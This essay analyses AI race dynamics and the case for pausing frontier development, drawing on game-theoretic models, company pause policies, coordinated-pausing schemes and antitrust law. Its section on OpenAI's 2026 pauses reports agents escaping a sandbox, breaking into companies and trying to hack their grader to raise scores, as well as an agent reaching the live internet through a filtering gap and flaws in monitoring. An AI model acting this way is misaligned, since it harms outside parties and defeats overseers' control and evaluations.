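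Finally, A may misjudge B. If A holds back and B rushes, A ends up 0.15 worse off than if it had rushed. If A rushes when B would have held back, A ends up 0.175 worse off than if it had held back, or 0.325 worse off if B then joins the race. Distrusting B is therefore no safer than trusting it in this example. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies tend to act on such ambiguous, game-theoretic evidence. He favours limited pauses that end if nobody follows. If a short trial pause left A only 0.03 worse off when B failed to follow, a 15 percent chance of success would justify it.

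### What formal race models add

In the table, each country chooses only once, between two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so when µ is low, skipping precautions matters more than skill. A team's "enmity", e, measures how much it minds another team's success. At e = 1 it minds that as much as a disaster, and at e = 0.5 it values a rival's success at 0.5, as A does in the table.

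Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

With µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving e, the enmity between teams, reduces it to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with µ and e at 1, it goes from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead.

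Information can have the opposite effect when developers are able to respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous a race would be:

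- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down first reduces its profit by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. These firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down.

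Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. If rivals see a new AI model only when its developer releases it, a developer that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, when the hazard can never rise too high, pacing can be sustained only if that delay is short enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the teams choose once and cannot reward restraint or respond to cheating, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how hard they have to compete.

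*Racing to Ruin* has a closer parallel to the 46 percent threshold. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy" type that never stops, and it learns only after a delay that the rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Above about 17 percent, a firm does better to stop first than to race forever. The thresholds are low because, in this model, a race that neither firm stops is certain to end in disaster. Faster detection does not always help, since each firm may then keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

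Other models have more pessimistic results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the catastrophe would hit both of them and so cancels out when each compares its options. That is plausible if somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, but much less plausible if both players can wait, since waiting together lowers the risk in Carlsmith's example.

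*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt the stag hunt. In its model, three labs choose what share of their compute to use to make AI more capable. When they race, they use half, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06 percent and the probability to 6 percent. But a voluntary pledge to follow that rule would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

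Carlsmith's players must either hold back or rush, and a player who rushes alone adds 40 percentage points of risk. Gan's labs can speed up slightly, which adds only a little danger. Part of that danger falls on rivals, while the lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of being further ahead. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. For the three labs acting together, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. If only one lab adopts the joint rule, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

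In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two racing labs to 81 percent with four or five. Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so the model cannot show that real competition is that strong. But the temptation to cheat slightly does not depend on the exact figures. Two developers could sincerely prefer a joint pause to a race and still each go a little faster than agreed, so verification would have to detect small violations as well as an open return to racing.

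## One company or one country slowing down alone

A developer without an agreement with its rivals still has to choose its own speed. Holding back alone gave the worst result in the payoff table for two countries, but each country there had an even chance of winning and could only hold back or rush. A developer that is well ahead can also slow down for a while and still finish first.

### Burning a lead and dropping out

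Burning a lead means using some of it to work on safety while staying ahead. The argument for doing this is that being first does nothing for safety by itself. A developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability four months before anyone else wastes that advantage if it presses on at once. It could instead use the four months to test and secure its models without being overtaken by a more careless competitor. However, it would lose revenue and use up lead time that it might need more later.

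Some campaigners for a pause make a moral case for dropping out, which means accepting that others will pull ahead. They hold that no developer should advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. The practical case is that the remaining developers would have one fewer competitor to outrun and one fewer source of ideas to imitate. In Gan's model, having one fewer competitor would lower risk by 22 percentage points if one of three racing labs left, but by almost nothing if one of five did.

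Gan treats all labs as alike, but a lab that leaves for the sake of safety is probably more careful than those that stay. *Pause For Thought* raises this problem with unenforced pauses, which set back the companies that care most about safety because those companies are the most likely to comply. A lab that drops out also loses the ability to study the strongest models and much of its influence over how others build them.

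### What a four-month lead can buy

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, meaning that the rival needs four months to build what the developer has today. If the developer stops completely and the rival keeps its usual speed, the rival catches up after four months. If the developer works at half speed instead, its lead lasts eight months, during which it does four months of work. However it slows down, the developer can delay its work by only four months in total before the rival catches up.

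Rivals can shrink that budget. A rival with access to the leader's released models can train on their answers and reach the same capabilities faster than the leader did. Staff who move to a rival take knowledge with them, and researchers may be more willing to leave a lab that has stopped training. The table uses illustrative figures to show how these leaks would affect the budget.

| During the pause | Longest full stop before the rival draws level |
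|---|---|
| The rival keeps its usual speed | 4 months |
| The rival hires staff whose knowledge saves it one month | 3 months |
| The rival moves 50% faster by copying released models | 2.7 months |
| The rival does both | 2 months |
| The rival does both, and the leader keeps one month in reserve | 1.3 months |

Part of the lead is worth keeping in reserve, because a leader that uses it all up ends up in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Theft of the model itself would be worse than any of these leaks, because it would let a rival wipe out most of the lead at once.

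In Scott Alexander's "surgical pause", the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rivals catch up, to use its lead as efficiently as possible. *Pause For Thought* gives a deliberately absurd example in which the West is on the verge of dangerous AI, China is two years behind, and the ideal pause lasts 1.9999 years. A single leading lab could do this without an agreement or a law, and Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier DeepMind had promised something like this, with varying believability.

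The plan requires two numbers that nobody knows. One is the time left before AI becomes dangerous. A developer that uses its four-month pause a year too early learns from weaker models and has no time left to study the stronger ones. The other is the size of the lead. Suppose the developer thinks its lead is equally likely to be two, four or six months. If it paused for the average of four months, it would end up two months behind in one case out of three and level with its rival in another. To be sure of not falling behind, it could pause for only two months. The supporters of the surgical pause whom Alexander describes recommend being very conservative about both numbers, which is sensible but gives up much of the time the plan was supposed to gain.

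### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work three times between July and October 2026, each time in response to a particular failure or warning and without waiting for anyone to join it.

The first interruption followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model on cybersecurity tasks. Axios reports that agents running on these models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score. The agents had treated Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Its chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped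 because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported in *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026) that OpenAI's immediate response was to stop running frontier models in research clusters where they might execute code. On August 7 OpenAI also paused some work on Astra, its next major model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a danger threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

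OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two reasons for a wider slow-down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, adds that some of this work had already resumed, while the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to observe the models and test its safeguards. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

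The main change was that OpenAI now required automatic monitoring of every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processed during reinforcement learning, for all models at least as capable as Sol. The system was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Constantin estimates that it requires about 20 percent more compute. If compute limits the monitored work, the same chips now do about 17 percent less of it, equivalent to losing two months a year. The monitoring could therefore slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did.

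The third interruption began on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further by attacking them.

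Training resumed on October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision on the wider halt to September 25. On that timing, the affected run was idle for 11 days and everything else for about six. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI meanwhile barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause also benefited organisations outside OpenAI.

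These cases weaken the claim that no lab can stop alone. OpenAI stopped while under commercial pressure. 刘 reports that the company's second-quarter revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was earning much more. On the day of the August announcement, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

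The pauses are much weaker evidence that a lab could stop alone for long. They lasted days or weeks, and each could end once a repair or test was complete. A pause to find out how to align a much more capable model has no such endpoint, and the lab would lose its lead without knowing whether the research was nearly finished.

Little is known about what rivals did during the pauses. Neither Reuters nor Condon reports that any competitor slowed down to match OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta had disclosed hacks by their own models. The clearest sign of influence is only a footnote in Anthropic's November essay, which mentions that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer. Anthropic may have taken note of OpenAI's procedures, but the footnote does not show that it paused when OpenAI did.

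Outsiders also struggled to judge what OpenAI had done. Some commenters quoted by 刘 pointed out that a safety pause looks the same from outside as a training run that has gone badly. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did examine OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

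### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

OpenAI decided on its pauses as events occurred, whereas Anthropic had tried to bind itself in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of precaution that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet take the precautions they required. The promise applied whatever rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

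The October 2024 revision kept the duty to pause but widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without comparable safeguards, or was about to. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding only a little to an existing risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

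In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. In the new text, as quoted by Futurism, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism also describes two other considerations, that no law bound Anthropic's competitors to similar rules and that safety research at a company that had stopped would go out of date as the others built more powerful models.

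The 2026 policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic considered itself the leader of the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The 2023 policy could have obliged Anthropic to drop out of the race, but the new one obliges it only to use up its lead. Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and the first depends on the same uncertain estimate that makes a surgical pause hard to plan.

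The argument for the change is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023, so the argument would have applied then too. By 2026, legislation that might have held everyone to similar standards had not passed. Company policies like this were partly meant to test precautions that legislators could later make compulsory, and they can do that without being unbreakable. But if a company withdraws a promise because competition has made it hard to keep, legislators have good reason not to rely on the voluntary promises that remain. The new policy gives more weight to published risk reports. The public can learn about a danger from these reports, but the reports do not stop the company from training its next model.

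### Anthropic's slow-down of November 2026

Nine months after giving up the general promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On November 30, it announced that it would delay its next training run until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That makes the delay a clearer case of burning a lead than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

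The other step was the experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei reasons that even two weeks would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, where a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends, and would give people time to study the model first. Under the law he proposes, regulators could extend the longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

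The wait slows progress more when models follow one another more quickly. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 percent to that time, and probably less because researchers can carry on with the previous model. A 90-day wait would add up to 50 percent. If AI systems could build a successor in two weeks, even the 14-day wait would halve the speed. The rule would therefore barely slow progress at the pace of 2026 and would matter most if AI systems were building their own successors, which is the situation Amodei designed it for. It would also face the most competitive pressure then, because a rival without such a rule would be moving twice as fast.

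Many users reacted with hostility. InfoQ quotes one who hoped that Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published its own proposals the same day. Another suspected that the two companies wanted the government to protect them from competition with Google, open-source developers and China. That motive could explain why they asked for rules that would bind everyone, but it fits Anthropic's own delay less well, because the delay gives competitors at least six weeks to gain ground.

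Amodei justifies keeping Anthropic near the front with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company shows that good practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to adopt them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this. He acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

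The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the effect on recruitment is real but thinks the trade-off is poor. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and so draws other companies into both races. That would be worthwhile only if the leading safety standards were good enough, and he considers Anthropic's woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others from second place, which weakens the case for being first. In response to the claim that Anthropic has made sacrifices in the past, Mowshowitz says that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

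The underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, six weeks and better procedures could be a meaningful part of the solution, and a careful company helps by staying ahead. If alignment needs many years of research, no company has a long enough lead to finish that research before competitors catch up, and the good practices that spread through the industry would make the race more orderly without making its outcome much safer.

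Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a different restraint in June, six days after Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he said that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, "by definition", not advance, and that no lab could use its best model to pull further ahead. Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he argued that a lab that says it wants to, and has the best model, should start by restraining itself.

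Howard's proposal goes further than Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the restriction would last as long as the lab remained in first place. But the frontier could still advance. A second lab could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to the second lab, and the first could use the new model to overtake it. The rule stops a lab from using its best model to build its next one, which is the tight loop that Amodei also wants to prevent, but it allows labs to take turns. It would spread power more evenly, but the leader would lose the margin it would need for a surgical pause later.

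### What a US slow-down would do to China

The same reasoning about leads applies to a country. A US law could slow every American company equally, so the lead that matters is the one over China. Condon reports that in September President Trump rejected any slow-down, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". A large lead somewhat weakens his case against slowing down, because a country that is far ahead is less likely to be overtaken if it slows down.

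In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published several ways for the US to do it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, recommend starting with simple measures and moving to better ones that are harder to carry out:

- A temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers.
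- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety.
- A limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research. The suggested rule allows only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, compared with 14 days at Anthropic. The government would choose between this and the minimum shares.
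- A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors, such as less than 1 percent existential risk a month.

They consider the risk limit ideal in principle, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let them advance when they could show it was safe. But they warn that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the rule vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. The example limit of 1 percent a month is also less strict than it may look, since it adds up to more than 11 percent over a year.

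The main objection to the US slowing down alone is that it would give up some of its lead, which it will need later. The closer the race is when AI becomes truly dangerous, the less time either country can spare for alignment, and the more convinced of the danger a government must be before it restrains its own companies. Slowing down now, while models are less dangerous, might leave the US without enough of a lead to pause when a pause would matter most. On this view, the US should seek an agreement first and keep its lead until it has one.

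Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing down in the US would slow China too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal, and less capable American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Both claims can be true, because China could slow down and still catch up.

Suppose the US is eight months ahead of China, and a share d of Chinese progress depends on new American advances. When the US slows down, that share of Chinese progress slows in proportion and the rest continues as before. Each month of progress the US gives up therefore closes the gap by 1 − d months, so the US can delay by 8/(1 − d) months before China catches up.

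| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new US advances | Delay the US can afford with an eight-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 25% | 10.7 months |
| 50% | 16 months |
| 80% | 40 months |

If the US slows down alone, its lead over China shrinks unless China's progress depends completely on the US, as the objection says. But the more of its progress China gets by copying the US, the longer the US can slow down for each month of lead it gives up, as the AI Futures Project says. The main question for policy is how much of China's progress comes from copying.

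The evidence from 2026 shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much it contributes to Chinese models' progress. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters' November report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

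Even the official's view does not imply that copying accounts for a large share of Chinese companies' progress. They only have to move faster than American companies to narrow the gap. If they moved 20 percent faster, and copying explained all of the difference, copying would account for just a sixth of their progress. Without it, an eight-month lead would stretch to 9.6 months on the calculation above. The lead would double only if copying accounted for half of their progress. Both the official and the people close to the developers have reasons to present distillation as they do, since the US wants to restrict it and the companies want credit for their own work.

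The table's assumption about timing also favors the AI Futures Project. A Chinese company that is eight months behind can keep learning from existing American models, so it might not slow down much until it had nearly caught up and had no newer American models to learn from. If so, the US would lose most of its lead at the usual rate. The world would still gain time, because both countries would then move more slowly, but they would be in the close race that the objection warns about.

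The effect of a US slowdown therefore depends largely on whether it delays releases or training. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so withholding new models from general release, as Anthropic has done, gives Chinese companies less to learn from without giving up any research lead. The first two options in *How to pace the US frontier* instead stop or limit training and shift compute to serving customers, which keeps existing models widely available for copying while the US lead shrinks. A government that adopted them would also want strict controls against distillation and better protection against theft, since even unreleased models can be stolen.

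Other countries might also respond by speeding up. *Pause For Thought* lists Nora Belrose's predictions that governments outside a pause would invest more to get ahead while they could, and that the researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for labs there, some of them remotely. Either response would shorten the time the US could delay without falling behind. China might instead take American restraint as a reason to relax, as it could in a stag hunt. The US might even have a case for dropping out entirely, since this might give China a large enough lead to be careful. That would help only if China used the lead for safety, and few American officials would take that risk.

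The US can also protect its lead by holding China back directly. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both support three bills in Congress that are meant to help do this. If the restrictions work, they slow the Chinese progress that does not depend on copying, which an American slow-down would not affect. The case for a short US slow-down is therefore strongest if the government combines it with tight controls on chips, distillation and theft. A slow-down of several years would use up any lead of only months unless China depended on American advances far more than the evidence of 2026 shows.

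## Promises to stop if others stop

A company that thinks it would fall too far behind if it slowed down alone can still announce the terms on which it would slow down. It gives up almost nothing by making this conditional commitment until the others join, because it can keep up with them if they refuse. It can make the promise on its own, before anyone negotiates an agreement.

In the earlier example of two countries, A had to be 46 percent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself, because holding back while B rushed ahead was the worst result. A promise to stop only if B stops lowers that threshold. If A can return to the race as soon as it sees B cheating, and has an 80 percent chance of noticing in time, it needs to be only about 15 percent sure of B. If A has no way of noticing, the figure goes back to 46 percent, so how well the promise protects A depends on how well A can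 detect cheating.

Published promises also show who is blocking a pause. Axios reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the labs' inability to slow down alone. Any lab can blame competition, whether or not it would stop if the pressure went away. If four of the five leading developers had published matching promises, the fifth would have to explain to legislators and its own staff why it had not.

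Matching promises do not start a pause by themselves. If two parties each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep racing without breaking their word. Somebody has to collect the promises and set a date for everyone to stop together.

### What a usable promise has to name

A promise is usable if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. It has to name the parties whose restraint counts, since "everyone at the frontier" might include a lab that nobody has heard of yet. It has to say what triggers the pause and which activities stop, or a company could suspend releases and keep training. It also has to state what proof the company will accept from others and offer in return, how the pause ends, and what the company may do if another party cheats.

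Anthropic came closest to promising to stop if others did, with its conditional commitment of June 2026. But the wording, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not commit his company to stopping when he said "I think so" in January. He was talking about advocating a pause that every competitor would join. According to Axios, Altman told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the employees' petition. He did not say in either remark what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed down.

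An older pledge was firmer in that it did not depend on what rivals did. In 2024, 16 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, pledged not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Hassabis, January 2026 | 16 companies, 2024 |
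|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Developers "at or near the frontier", unnamed | Every competitor | Each signatory separately |
| Trigger | The others slow down or pause | Knowing that all would pause | Risks the company cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| What stops | Frontier development, undefined | Nothing specified | Developing or deploying the model |
| Proof | Required, method left open | None | Published outlines of how each company measures risk |
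| Way out | Needed, but not set | None | Implied: adequate mitigation |

Krueger's proposed path to an international pause starts with company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition instead urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.

### From a failed test to a restart

The most detailed plan for such a promise dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that frontier developers should all pause certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

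1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
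4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Under the second step, participants could not release frontier models openly, because nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026 followed much of this plan, but without the third step. OpenAI had announced the danger, so other developers knew about it, but no rival is known to have paused in response.

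Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table gives Felstead's assessment of the antitrust risk, except in the last row, where the risk follows from his view of a statute.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who allows a restart | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it | Little |
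| Pausing agreement | The developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | A developer can keep going and pay the penalty | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor working for all of them | The auditor | Companies must trust it with decisions that could cost them billions | Lower, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them | Largely gone |

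Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least and think the law should eventually require pausing. Until then, they favour the mutual auditor. They also recommend that the Frontier Model Forum, which four leading AI companies set up in 2023, make a pausing commitment a condition of membership.

They leave the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as "similar". A narrow definition of similarity would let most rivals carry on, while a broad one would stop companies whose models had passed every test.

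Companies might also abuse the scheme. A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a lagging one could do so to catch up. Developers could train models to pass the tests, or give auditors one version and release another. OpenAI's documentation shows that the version of GPT-4 its auditors tested differed from the one it released. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions and technical checks that the two versions match. These would help against a cheating company, but models can also try to cheat without their developer wanting them to. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack their grader, though no one at OpenAI wanted them to.

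Their reassurance about China has held up less well. They thought Chinese companies were unlikely to catch up during a pause, partly because fear of the Communist Party's reaction gave those companies less reason to build frontier language models. By July 2026, Axios was describing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap. The other reasons they gave, that pauses would be short and that export controls limit China's access to chips, still have some force.

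### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

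Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

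The law poses the greatest risk to the best-designed pauses. Firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence that the companies have made an agreement. A company that publishes a conditional promise on its own initiative has made no agreement, so it should face little risk. The risk would grow if its rivals published matching promises and all the companies stopped on the same day, because a court could infer an agreement from their conduct. European law has a similar prohibition, and Alaga and Schuett warn that even discussing plans to pause could breach it.

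They suggest that companies make their commitments independently and let an auditor or regulator pass on news of failed tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues more generally that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. In a follow-up article for Lawfare, he proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

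Guidance would make a federal case less likely, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A federal statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would solve more of the problem, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, since they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

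### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 separates what one company can do from what needs rivals or governments:

1. **Embedded evaluators (unconditional for Anthropic).** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
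2. **Coordination among democracies (conditional).** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination (conditional).** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their reports could give rivals some of the proof that the June promise lacked.

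Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step, in which the companies would slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, so governments could start talks before the companies agree. He does not say how many companies would have to join before Anthropic accepted a limit, or what the limit would be.

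### What the White House Accord leaves out

On September 29, 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they committed themselves to four layers of control:

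- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes problems.

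The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

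None of the reported terms requires a company to pause. The closest is the duty to fix problems, but a company could keep training while it fixed them. The accord also has no equivalent of the third step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, so if one company failed an audit, the other five would not have to be told or do anything in response.

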